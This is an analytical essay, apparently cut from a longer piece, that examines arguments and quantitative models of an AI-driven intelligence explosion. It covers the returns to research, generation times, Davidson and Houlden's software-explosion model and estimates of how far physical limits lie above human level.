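Chollet also held that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture, so a better brain alone would achieve little. He suggested that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. Yudkowsky grants that any mind needs some experience but denies that it must need a lot. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, started with no experience of the game and surpassed all human players after three days of playing against itself. The reasoning is sound, but Go is a favorable case because the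 program could play as many games as needed inside a computer and always learned who had won. An AI researcher often has to wait for a costly training run.

Another objection is that people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world. Yudkowsky replies that all human brains have nearly the same design, and that John von Neumann's was not 100 times larger than average or 10,000 times faster. A chimpanzee who judged what intelligence can do by looking at the cleverest chimpanzees would conclude that nobody could walk on the Moon. This is a good defence of the claim that intelligence can exceed the human level, but it does not support the proportionality thesis, because a much more intelligent system might still find its own successor very hard to improve.

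Chollet next argued that it takes a whole civilisation to build an AI, so no single AI could build a better one. This fails as a general rule, because human skill at Go also took a civilisation to develop, and AlphaGo Zero surpassed it alone. Yudkowsky adds that Garry Kasparov once beat thousands of chess players who were coordinating their moves online. AI design could still be an exception, but an AI project could run many copies of a system, and Yudkowsky thinks it matters little whether one agent or a hundred do the work.

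Chollet and Yudkowsky disagree less about bottlenecks than they seem to. Chollet claimed that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky asks what would happen if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster while using ordinary computers, and guesses that progress might be only 50 times faster. Bottlenecks would then remove 95% of the speed-up, but what remained would still be large. This is only a guess, but it addresses the relevant quantity, which is how much faster progress would be despite the bottlenecks.

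He calls the inference from "growth has limits" to "growth is nothing to worry about" the "bounded, therefore harmless" fallacy. A supernova's heat is also finite, but a fireproof suit would not protect anyone from it. This comparison is a fair answer to someone who claims only that all growth ends. It does not answer a critic who gives reasons for a low limit, because it only works if the limit is very high.

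MIRI's reply cites world GDP as a counterexample to Chollet's claim that self-improving systems never grow exponentially in practice. One counterexample refutes a universal claim, and Chollet's own example of investing, where returns compound, would have served as well. But an economy that grows by a few per cent a year is hardly the explosion Good had in mind. Yudkowsky broadly accepts that science has recently advanced at a steady pace. He blames human bureaucracies, which he would not expect to hamper a single unified AI, but offers no evidence for this explanation. Progress would also be steady if discoveries were getting harder to make, and an AI doing research would then face the same problem.

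Yudkowsky shows that an explosion is not impossible, since several of Chollet's arguments would also have ruled out things that have already happened. Chollet's evidence that research gets harder survives this criticism, and it makes an explosion less likely.

### Which systems are like AI research?

Thorstad also uses the example of world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A 1960 model projected an infinite population by 2026, but the United Nations projection he cites levels off at around 11 billion. But the economist Michael Kremer found that the population growth rate rose in proportion to population size over roughly the last million years, so this feedback loop accelerated for a very long time before it slowed.

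The chain reaction in a nuclear bomb stops within a tiny fraction of a second, but by then it has destroyed a city.

Teaching is a harder case for defenders of the argument. Chalmers reports that a teacher in one of his audiences noticed that Good's argument applies almost word for word to teachers. A "superteacher" could teach others to be even better teachers, who could do the same in turn, so there should be a teaching explosion, but there has never been one. Chalmers suggests that a slightly better teacher may not produce equally improved pupils, and that the limited capacity of the human brain would bring diminishing returns. AI design may well differ in both respects, but Good's wording gives no reason to think so.

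Using such cases requires deciding which of them AI research resembles. That depends on how strongly the loop's output increases its input and how much room there is for improvement, so the argument still needs the premises that the comparison was supposed to replace.

### Evidence for and against each premise

AI systems already do some AI research, such as writing code and running experiments, but it is not yet known whether they can do all the parts that matter. Tests of research taste would be especially useful. Researchers could ask a model to choose between untried projects, then carry out all of them and see how well it chose. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* reports a first formal theory of what makes a problem promising, which might eventually lead to a benchmark. If models kept improving at coding but still chose projects poorly, people would remain the bottleneck.

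One could test whether better AI does better research by giving successive models the same computing budget and the same unsolved problem, then comparing the systems they produce. Another question is whether having more researchers can make up for their being less capable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* points out that the standard economic model implies that enough first-year computer-science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and calls this implausible. If it is, running more copies of a mediocre system will not keep the feedback loop going.

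Whether gains outrun difficulty is the hardest premise to test, and one good generation would prove little. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) recommends tracking several generations and recording how much each one gains, how long it takes, what resources it uses and whether the gains carry over to other fields. In the simulations in *Efficiency vs Capability*, learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, and learning every other input would remove 24%. Existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. Ho and Whitfill think experiments are the best way to improve the evidence. Forethought suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, or how long each trip around the loop takes. If computing power stayed fixed and each generation brought a smaller gain than the last in no less time,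 that would count against an explosion.

None of these measurements would show how much room there is above human level, because a feedback loop can run equally well under a low or a high ceiling until it gets close. Evidence on that has to come from physics and from tasks on which machines have already passed the best humans. If there were a ceiling near human level, several quite different methods would probably stall at about the same score on tasks whose scoring allows higher ones, which did not happen in Go.

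## How a feedback loop with a ceiling behaves

The simplest model of a self-improvement loop makes the speed of progress proportional to a power of the ability already reached:

dA/dt = kAᵐ

An exponent of 1 gives ordinary exponential growth, and an exponent of 2 gives the hyperbolic example from earlier. With an exponent of m, each doubling takes 2^(1 − m) times as long as the one before, so when m is 0.5, each doubling takes 41% longer than the last.

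Any exponent above 1 makes growth hyperbolic, because the doubling times then shrink by a constant factor and add up to a finite total. Starting from A₀, the formula reaches infinity at

t* = A₀^(1 − m) / ((m − 1)k)

In the earlier example, where A₀ was 1 and k was 0.1 per year, that took ten years. With m at 1.1 instead of 2, it would take a hundred years. An exponent just above 1 may therefore make little difference for a long time.

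Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by Toby Ord of Oxford University, shows where the exponent could come from. It starts with a growth model by the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δ Lᵖ A^(1 − β)

Here L is research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent p is usually below 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If the number of researchers is fixed, any β above zero makes growth slower than exponential.

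Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run, so L rises in proportion to A. The exponent on A becomes

m = 1 + p − β

Growth is hyperbolic if p is larger than β, that is, if the returns to research, r = p/β, are above 1. This is the same comparison as the one between b and c in the discussion of Chollet.

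Ord points out that A in this model is efficiency, so the model describes an explosion in the number of AI researchers, not in their intelligence. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### Adding a ceiling

In Jones's model, diminishing returns slow progress but never stop it. Ord regards this as a by-product of the power law, and adds a damping term that starts tiny and eventually dominates:

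dA/dt = f(A) − f(A)²/K

f(A) is the speed without damping, for example kAᵐ. Growth stops where f(A) = K, so K is a speed here and not a level of ability as it was in the logistic equation. If f(A) is 0.1A², a ceiling at A = 1,000 requires K = 100,000.

With that ceiling and a start at 1, ability reaches 10 after nine years and 100 after 9.9 years. The undamped formula gives infinity at ten years, and about six days after that point ability passes 990, which is 99% of the ceiling. If the ceiling is a million instead of a thousand, ability reaches 99% of it about nine minutes after the ten-year point. The height of the ceiling therefore has almost no effect on when a hyperbolic loop levels off, whereas the same change doubled the time to the inflection point on the two logistic curves compared earlier.

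The slowdown would also be harder to foresee. At a tenth of the ceiling, logistic growth is 10% slower than it would be without a ceiling, but damped hyperbolic growth is only 1% slower. The damped hyperbola's percentage growth rate keeps rising until ability reaches 58% of the ceiling, and its absolute speed keeps rising until 71%. If forecasters waited for growth to slow before predicting a plateau, ability would already be more than halfway to the ceiling.

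These percentages depend on the damping term, which Ord chose for convenience. Damping could come from running out of room for improvement, or from the difficulty of managing a system as it grows larger and more complex. That difficulty could stop improvement while the system is still far from optimal.

### Generation time

In the example above, ability goes from 100 to 990 in six weeks. The equation allows this because it assumes that every gain feeds back at once. In practice, each trip around the loop takes some generation time, because someone has to design the next system, train it and put it to work. Ord therefore models the loop in steps:

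Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

Suppose f(A) = A² and A starts at 1. The next five values are 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. If each loop takes a year, ability rises more than three-million-fold in five years. It is still finite on every date, whereas the smooth equation with the same f reaches infinity after one year.

If the generation time has any floor, only a finite number of loops can finish before a given date. Each loop adds a finite amount, so the total gain by that date is also finite, however quickly the gains grow.

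Without a floor on loop time, ability can again become infinite in a finite time. If the first loop takes a year and each one after that takes half as long as the last, infinitely many loops fit into two years, so ability would become infinite even if it rose by only 1 per loop. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a version of this in 1985. If AIs took over the work of doubling computer speeds, and each doubling made them think twice as fast, the doublings might take two years, one year, six months and so on, with infinite speed after four years. But the times have to shrink fast enough. If the nth loop takes 1/n years, the total time grows without limit and no singularity occurs.

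Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to come arbitrarily close to zero. A successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines might take decades to design, and better training methods take months. An AI can rewrite the software tools around a fixed model in seconds, but such changes are only a small part of what makes AI better, so he expects their gains to run out quickly.

Progress can be fast even if there is a floor on how long each loop takes. If each loop took the minimum time of one week and raised ability by 10%, ability would rise 142-fold in a year.

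Ord combines the floor and the ceiling in a trajectory with four phases:

1. Human researchers do the work, and ability grows exponentially.
2. AI systems take over more of the research and the generation time falls. The growth rate climbs, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its floor. Growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate.
4. Ability nears its ceiling, and the curve turns out to be logistic.

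This assumes that each loop improves ability by a constant proportion. Ord finds that quite plausible but has no data for it. If each loop added a constant amount, growth in the third phase would be linear. The logistic objection concerns only the fourth phase.

Growth can be a problem even if its curve keeps the same shape. Ord notes that if AI simply made research ten times faster, each year would bring as much progress as humans alone would make in a decade.

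### Why local measurements cannot settle the matter

As noted earlier, data from a limited period cannot show whether growth is heading for infinity. The time needed to get there depends on the speed of progress at every future level of ability:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

A measurement covers only a short stretch of this integral. In the equation dA/dt = A log A, with natural logarithms, a 1% rise in A always increases the speed by more than 1%, so the measured exponent is above 1 at every level. Yet A never becomes infinite in finite time. It grows as an exponential of an exponential, which Kurzweil thought more plausible than a true singularity. When A is about 22,000, the measured exponent is 1.1, and an observer at that point could not tell this process from dA/dt = kA^1.1, in which A does reach infinity in finite time.

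Rising growth rates don't prove that a quantity will become infinite by some finite date. Ord describes a measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continued, the measure would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is faster than any exponential but finite on every date.

A ceiling is just as hard to detect. In the damped example, an observer at a tenth of the ceiling would measure an exponent of 1.98 instead of 2. No existing measure of AI ability is anywhere near precise enough to show that difference.

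Ord still counts a measured exponent above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as limited evidence against it. He also suggests tracking how the exponent changes, and how far and how fast the generation time can fall.

Whether progress shows a singularity can depend on how it is measured. Suppose an AI system's success rate on some set of tasks rises from 90% to 99%, then 99.9%, and finally 100%. The success rate levels off, but the average number of tasks per failure rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000 and then to infinity. Ord compares METR's time horizon to the second measure. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the sort of task METR sets, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples.

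### Estimating the returns to research

The returns to research, r, are the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If both have grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by that of research effort.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, which gives

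r ≈ ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

This is exactly on the threshold, and small changes in the inputs would move r above or below it. The estimates of software progress they list include 2.5-fold a year for the initial training of the largest models, and tenfold a year for all software improvements together. With research effort still tripling, the first gives an r of 0.83 and the second an r of 2.1. Research effort is uncertain too, partly because nobody outside the companies knows how they divide their spending among staff, experiments and running AI researchers.

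Other estimates of r are somewhat higher. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else interfered, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. But if software has a ceiling, r has to fall to zero there, so it could not stay in that range indefinitely.

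A 2025 Forethought report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that the returns could be high enough for progress to accelerate after full automation. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden then examined how large and how fast the acceleration might be. They say that both reports draw heavily on the same estimates from Epoch AI, so the reports' agreement is not independent confirmation.

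Their estimate of r starts from data on computer vision, where training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for every doubling of researchers. They then adjust it five times:

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| None (the computer-vision data) | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and other gains after initial training | 4 |
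| The supply of chips for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to find new algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software improves up to 2030 | 1.2 |

The result is close to the starting point only because large guesses in opposite directions nearly cancel. The doubling for capability matters most. It is based on small machine-learning experiments, which suggested a factor of about 1.7, and on studies of human productivity, which suggested about 2.5. If we leave it out and keep the other steps in proportion, r is about 0.6.

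Davidson and Houlden checked what happens if they count only efficiency gains. They got an r of 1 to 2 and thought a value above 1 fairly likely, but this check leaves out the last three reductions in the table.

To reflect the uncertainty, they let r range from a third of 1.2 to three times 1.2, or 0.4 to 3.6, with equal probability for equal ratios. The chance that r starts above 1 is then

ln(3.6/1) / ln(3.6/0.4) ≈ 58%

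Their statement that progress will probably (about 60%) accelerate after the initial jump follows from the range they chose, so it adds no evidence.

While people still do much of the research, whether the loop accelerates depends on r and two other quantities: how much a gain in AI ability adds to research effort, and how much a gain in software efficiency adds to AI ability. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the three together. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is that one more point on the index makes research at least 15% more productive.

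To estimate how close the loop is to sustaining an acceleration by itself, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained about 16 points since February 2025, when the measured benefit of AI was close to zero, so each point raised productivity by about 9%. The real figure is probably lower, because people tend to overestimate such gains. The loop was therefore too weak to sustain an acceleration over that period, although Cunningham and colleagues think it is getting stronger. r could still be above 1, because it describes what would happen after AI had taken over all of the research.

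### Davidson and Houlden's model

Davidson and Houlden's scenario begins when an AI company replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The company's stock of chips stays the same from then on. Davidson and Houlden define a doubling of software as any improvement that helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would.

The model then goes from one doubling to the next. S is the level of software, t the time elapsed, D the length of a doubling and N the number of doublings from the start to the ceiling:

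Sₙ₊₁ = 2Sₙ

tₙ₊₁ = tₙ + Dₙ

Dₙ₊₁ = Dₙ × 2^(p(1/rₙ − 1))

rₙ₊₁ = rₙ − r₀/N

The third line determines whether progress speeds up. If r is above 1, the exponent is negative and the next doubling is shorter, while an r below 1 makes it longer. This is the power law from the start of the section, with m = 1 + p(1 − 1/r). The fourth line adds the ceiling by lowering r by the same amount with each doubling, until r reaches zero after N doublings and no further progress is possible.

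A user of the model has to supply four inputs:

- The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves once AI takes over the research. It ranges from 2 to 32, with a median of 8.
- The returns to research, r₀, range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- The distance to the ceiling ranges from 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of training efficiency, based partly on a comparison with how efficiently people learn.
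- The last input, p, is how strongly extra AI labour speeds up research. Its central value is 0.3, so doubling the labour makes progress 23% faster.

An initial speed-up of 8 is far smaller than the 900-fold increase in labour, and the paper's simple economic model shows why the two can differ so much. In the model, 30 times as many researchers make progress only 2.8 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work and compete for chips. Thinking 30 times as fast avoids the duplication and speeds up progress by a further factor of 5.5. Multiplying the two factors gives a total speed-up of about 15.

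A survey of five AI researchers produced a similar range. Their direct guesses imply that software progress would be about 10 times as fast, and their guesses about separate sources of improvement imply 28 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median partly because weaker AI systems may have made the easiest improvements by then.

They ran the model many times with inputs drawn at random from these ranges:

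| Amount of AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

A year's worth of progress here means the recent yearly gain in AI from better software and more chips combined. Davidson and Houlden assume that each has contributed half, so without new chips, three years' worth of overall progress requires six years' worth of software progress. At the recent pace of one doubling every three months, that is 24 doublings.

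For comparison, about three years passed between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, and another three between ChatGPT's first model and o3, one of OpenAI's early reasoning models. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact percentages. They are more confident that average progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as before, but that it would not be 30 times as fast without a major new approach to AI.

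### A worked run

The model can be worked through by hand. This example uses the central values for r, p and the initial speed-up, and puts the ceiling 40 doublings away, at about a trillion times the starting level of software. The first doubling takes 0.375 months, or just over 11 days, which is the recent doubling time of three months divided by 8.

| Doublings completed | Software compared with the start | Months taken | Months at the recent pace |
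|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 128 times | 2.4 | 21 |
| 10 | about 1,000 times | 3.4 | 30 |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 7.6 | 60 |
| 24 | about 17 million times | 11 | 72 |
| 30 | about 1 billion times | 28 | 90 |

After seven doublings, r drops below 1 and each doubling starts to take longer than the last. Exponential growth is ending at this point, but another 17 doublings follow in the next eight and a half months, which brings the total to three years' worth of AI progress in 11 months.

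The run levels off. The 29th doubling takes longer than three months, so by then progress is slower than it was before AI took over. The 36th doubling takes about 22 years, so in practice software would stall well short of its theoretical ceiling.

If r had stayed at 1.2, the doublings would have kept getting shorter and the modelled improvement would have become infinite after about 11 months. With the ceiling, the improvement is 17-million-fold and arrives at roughly the same time.

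Acceleration adds surprisingly little speed. The first doubling takes just over 11 days, and the shortest, the eighth, takes just under 10. If every doubling had taken as long as the first, 20 of them would have taken 7.5 months instead of 7.6. Nearly all of the speedup comes from the initial eightfold jump. With a twofold jump, the same 20 doublings would take 30 months, and with a 32-fold jump they would take less than two months.

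For the same reason, progress can still come in a burst when r is below 1. If r starts at 0.8 and everything else stays the same, each doubling takes longer than the one before, but the first ten take 5.3 months instead of the usual 30, and the first 20 take 28 months instead of 60. Whether r exceeds 1 therefore matters less in the first few months than the prominence of the debate suggests.

The height of the ceiling affects later growth more than early growth. Moving the ceiling from 40 doublings away to 80 shortens the time for the first 20 doublings from 7.6 months to 6.2, and for the first 30 from 28 months to just under 10.

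### What the model leaves out

Some omissions make the forecast too cautious. A real company would probably keep buying chips, and better AI could speed up chip design and earn money for more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes feedback from other kinds of research and from the wider economy. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. The singularity is not meant as a literal infinity, but the extra feedback loops clearly make acceleration easier.

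Davidson and Houlden also assume that nobody pauses the work to check that the new systems are safe. They leave out the possibility that AI finds a radically better approach, or that the current one stops producing gains soon after AI takes over the work. The steady fall in r is also a guess. Returns might collapse early, or hold up until software is within a factor of ten of its ceiling.

A more serious problem is that the model sets no minimum time between generations. In the worked run, software doubles about every ten days, but Chan and colleagues note that training a leading AI model can take three months or more. If each improvement required a new training run, every generation would have to be more than 500 times better than the last to keep that pace. Companies can improve an existing AI model without retraining it from scratch, but nobody knows how much improvement that allows.

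Davidson and Houlden tested a version in which the AI uses part of each software gain to shorten training. The chance of three years' progress within one year hardly changed, rising from 56% to 57%. But in that version, training time halves whenever the pace of progress doubles, with no lower limit. Ord finds this assumption implausible, so the test does not show that the result would hold if training time had a minimum.

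The model also treats a doubling of AI labour as equally useful whether there are a thousand AI researchers or a billion. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that this cannot be right. However many engineers join a robot factory, they will not double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements one after another. Better tools can let more researchers work usefully at once, but people or AI systems have to invent those tools too.

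The outcome then depends on how quickly such tools improve. If they keep pace with the growth in research labour, the standard result holds. If they improve more slowly than labour grows but faster than the technology itself improves, an explosion still occurs but takes longer. If they improve more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it climb indefinitely.

In Trammell's model, therefore, an r below 1 in the historical data still rules out an explosion on a fixed stock of chips, but an r above 1 no longer shows that one will happen. He nevertheless expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, and thinks AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people. He suggests giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents stop helping.

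Finally, the model gives software a single level, whereas AI may be good at improving some parts of a system and poor at improving others. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could produce a short growth spurt. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training an AI system, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if it made that process free, the total cost would fall by only half. Some parts also have low ceilings. Code that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can at most become twice as fast, while other algorithms have improved by several orders of magnitude and may have much further to go.

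## How far above human level the limits may lie

Any model of the feedback loop needs the height of the ceiling as an input, and estimating that height involves a lot of guesswork. The most complete attempt is Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note that leaves out regulation and other human obstacles. It measures the distance to the limits in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Better software, better chips and more chips can all increase effective compute.

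### Software, chips and energy

For software, Forethought compares AI with human learning. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, then 30 years of learning (about 10⁹ seconds) takes 10²⁴ operations. Forethought's note, which predates OpenAI's GPT-6 models, assumes that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹. If an operation is equally useful in both, GPT-6 needs 100,000 times as much computing as a person to learn as much, so software could improve by five orders of magnitude just by matching human efficiency. It might then surpass human efficiency by 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, an estimate Forethought takes from Davidson and Houlden. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

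For chips, the limit comes from a law of physics called Landauer's principle. Erasing one bit of information uses at least this much energy:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature, one joule is enough for about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures. An operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one loses at least 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. The limit is then about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Today's chips perform about 10¹³, so they could improve about three-million-fold, or a little over six orders of magnitude. Epoch AI sees room for only about a 200-fold gain within current chip technology, so most of that improvement would require technology that nobody has built. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle exceed this limit.

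Forethought uses available energy to estimate how many more chips could be run. Data centres use 1–1.5% of the world's electricity, and AI accounts for 10–20% of that, so AI chips use roughly 0.1–0.3%. Their share might rise a hundredfold, and solar power on Earth might raise the total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would give AI chips 300,000 times as much energy, or about five orders of magnitude more. Capturing the Sun's entire output would add another nine orders of magnitude.

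| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | 12 | 12 |
| Better chips | 6 | 18 |
| More chips, using energy captured on Earth | 5 | 23 |
| More chips, using all the Sun's output | 9 | 32 |

The hardware rows matter even if the software feedback loop is too weak to drive an intelligence explosion by itself. Forethought points out that software and chip technology might still drive one together.

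Steady exponential growth would cover these distances within a few decades. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that spending on computing hardware has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year, software efficiency 3-fold and computing power per dollar 1.5-fold. Suppose those rates continue, energy use grows in line with spending, and energy efficiency grows in line with computing power per dollar. Adding chips would then use up its five orders of magnitude on Earth in about 13 years, better software its 12 in about 25, and better chips their six in about 34. So the sceptics are right that growth at today's pace cannot last many decades, even with ceilings this high.

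### From a human lifetime to the limits of software

The software figure is the largest of those that need no solar panels in space, and the least certain. The ceiling in Davidson and Houlden's model is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away. They assume that the first AI able to automate AI research takes 10²⁸ operations to train, four orders more than a human lifetime of learning. Because both numbers are uncertain, they widen this gap to between two and six orders. Forethought's gap is one order larger only because it assumes a system that takes ten times as much computing to train. A less efficient starting point leaves more room for improvement because better software can then use more computing power.

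They then list the ways in which software could beat human learning:

| Possible gain over human learning | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Enough data for a network as large as the brain | 10 to 100,000 | Scaling results from language models |
| A larger share of relevant material | 3 to 10 | Hours an expert can study in a day |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 | Guess |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 | Guess |
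| The best of human variation in one system | 3 to 10 | Rough calculation from IQ differences |
| Better learning algorithms than evolution found | 3 to 30 | Guess |
| Direct communication between copies | 3 to 10 | Guess |

Multiplying the low figures gives about 7,000, and multiplying the high ones gives about 90 trillion, a range of 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden thought the top of the range looked extreme and suspected they had counted some gains twice, so they lowered it to 10. Adding the two to six orders of magnitude between AI and human learning gives a range of 6 to 16.

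The first row has by far the widest range. It relies on DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments, which found that a language model uses its computing budget best with about 20 pieces of training data per parameter. The brain's equivalent of parameters is its synapses, of which it has perhaps 10¹⁴. If it takes in one piece of data a second, it gets 10⁹ in 30 years, but it would need two million times as many to reach the Chinchilla ratio. A smaller network with more data could then match the brain with four or five orders of magnitude less computing. This option was not open to evolution, because the network would have to learn for thousands of years and no animal lives that long.

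Davidson and Houlden accept that the brain may follow a completely different rule. The figure of one piece of data a second is also doubtful, since eyes and ears deliver a continuous stream. If the right figure were two million, the shortfall would disappear.

Their range describes how much more ability software could get from a fixed amount of computing. It does not mean that anyone could train a human-level AI with 16 orders of magnitude less computing, which would be 10¹² operations, or about what a good laptop does in a second. This makes the range harder to check, because it assumes ability will keep rising with effective compute far beyond anything researchers have tested.

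### Reasons for a wider or narrower range

Davidson and Houlden concede that the gains they describe are much larger than any on record, which is a reason for caution. The largest gain Epoch AI had found was for GPT-2, whose training efficiency improved by two orders of magnitude in three years. At the threefold yearly rate that Genewein and colleagues use, even the low end of the range, six orders of magnitude, equals more than 12 years of software progress, and the high end equals over 33.

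The method also exaggerates the uncertainty. It multiplies all the low guesses together, and then all the high ones, which assumes that every guess is wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, the seven factors would combine to roughly 6.5 to 11.4 orders of magnitude instead of 4 to 14. But that calculation doesn't correct for the double counting, which could lower the whole range.

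Davidson and Houlden contrast their view with that of Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that a software explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude. Their doubt is about where progress would stall, which could be far below the physical limit. Forethought's Toby Ord lists several possible reasons. The best possible silicon chip might fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network might fall far short of the best possible software. Progress might also stop for lack of training data, or because of some weakness in the AI that started the process. The estimates of 12 or 32 orders of magnitude leave out all of these possibilities.

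There are also reasons to put the limits higher. Forethought's software figure covers only training efficiency, so other kinds of gain would add to it. Davidson and Houlden say the gains from escaping the brain's physical constraints and from better learning algorithms could each exceed their upper guess. The human genome can hold at most about 10⁹ bits of instructions for the brain's learning algorithm, whereas an AI could write a far more complicated one. Using the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars would add 11 orders of magnitude to the energy supply. But Ord notes that expansion beyond the solar system would be slow, and that the resources within reach would grow only with the cube of time.

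The best-supported part of the software estimate is the gap between AI and human learning efficiency. Human brains already reach that efficiency, so it must be physically possible. Even if all seven guesses were wrong and nothing could learn better than a human, Davidson and Houlden's figures would still leave two to six orders of magnitude of room for improvement. That range depends on the estimate of the brain's computing power.

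### Is human level a natural stopping point?

A common argument for a high ceiling is that evolution built the brain under limits that do not apply to computers. The brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, and it learns for only a few decades before it dies. Its signals travel at most 120 metres a second, and people can pass on what they know only through slow channels such as speech and writing. Genewein and colleagues add that an AI can think faster on better hardware, hold far more in working memory, and copy itself exactly, along with everything it has learned. They think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if we count groups of AI systems working together.

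The argument is strongest for energy. The brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 20 watts, or about 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule. That is five times as many as today's chips do, but 600,000 times fewer than the limit Forethought derives from Landauer's principle. A data centre can also use more power than a brain, and one that draws a gigawatt uses as much as 50 million brains.

Size is a less convincing reason to think the limits lie far above human level. Elephants and sperm whales have larger brains than people but do no science, so a bigger brain is not enough without the right organisation. The same could be true of larger AI models.

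Slow communication might even be an advantage. Genewein and colleagues describe Neil Lawrence's argument that people can take in and give out very little information compared with how much they process, so they have to form compact models of the world and of one another to plan and communicate. A machine that can exchange vast amounts of data may never need such models or learn to form them. Training on human writing seems to pass on some of our abstractions, but nobody knows whether that is enough.

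The brain's constraints show that it is probably far from the best possible mind, but they don't show that current methods can build a better one. Still, there would have to be a specific reason for progress to stop near human level. Limits from human biology don't obviously apply to computers, and limits from the difficulty of the problems could be at any level. The most plausible reason is that AI learns largely from human data, which might keep it near the level of the people who produced that data.

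Chess programs kept improving after they reached human level. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but Manheim notes in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that programs did not become much better than the best grandmasters until about a decade later. The best programs now completely dominate human players.

### What computing power buys in chess

Twelve orders of magnitude more effective compute could produce much less than a trillionfold increase in ability. Ed Felten, a computer scientist, used chess to make this point in a January 2018 post for CITP. Since the 1980s, chess programs' Elo ratings had risen in an almost straight line, while computing power and algorithms both improved exponentially. On the Elo scale, a player rated 100 points above an opponent should expect to win 64% of the points in a match.

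Felten suggested that designing better machines might work in the same way. If the speed of improvement depends only on the logarithm of intelligence, then

dA/dt = k log A

and A grows roughly as t log t, which is barely faster than a straight line. There would be no explosion.

Some readers objected that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure, as noted earlier. A rating of R corresponds to a strength of

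S = 10^(R/400)

The odds of one player beating another (ignoring draws) are the ratio of their strengths. Programs had been gaining about 50 rating points a year, which raises their strength by a third each year and doubles it every 2.4 years.

CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) accepts that both scales make the same predictions, and that changing the scale can turn a straight line into an exponential. Felten still considered Elo more natural, because chess officials had adopted it long before this dispute and each US Chess Federation skill class spans 200 points. That is a good reason to use Elo for comparing chess players, but it is little evidence of how valuable each extra point of ability would be in research.

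Changing the scale does not remove the diminishing returns, either. Felten puts growth in computing power at 60% a year. If strength rose 33% a year over the same period, each doubling of computing power multiplied the odds of winning by about 1.5. If algorithms improved as fast as hardware, as he suggests, each doubling of effective compute multiplied the odds by only 1.24.

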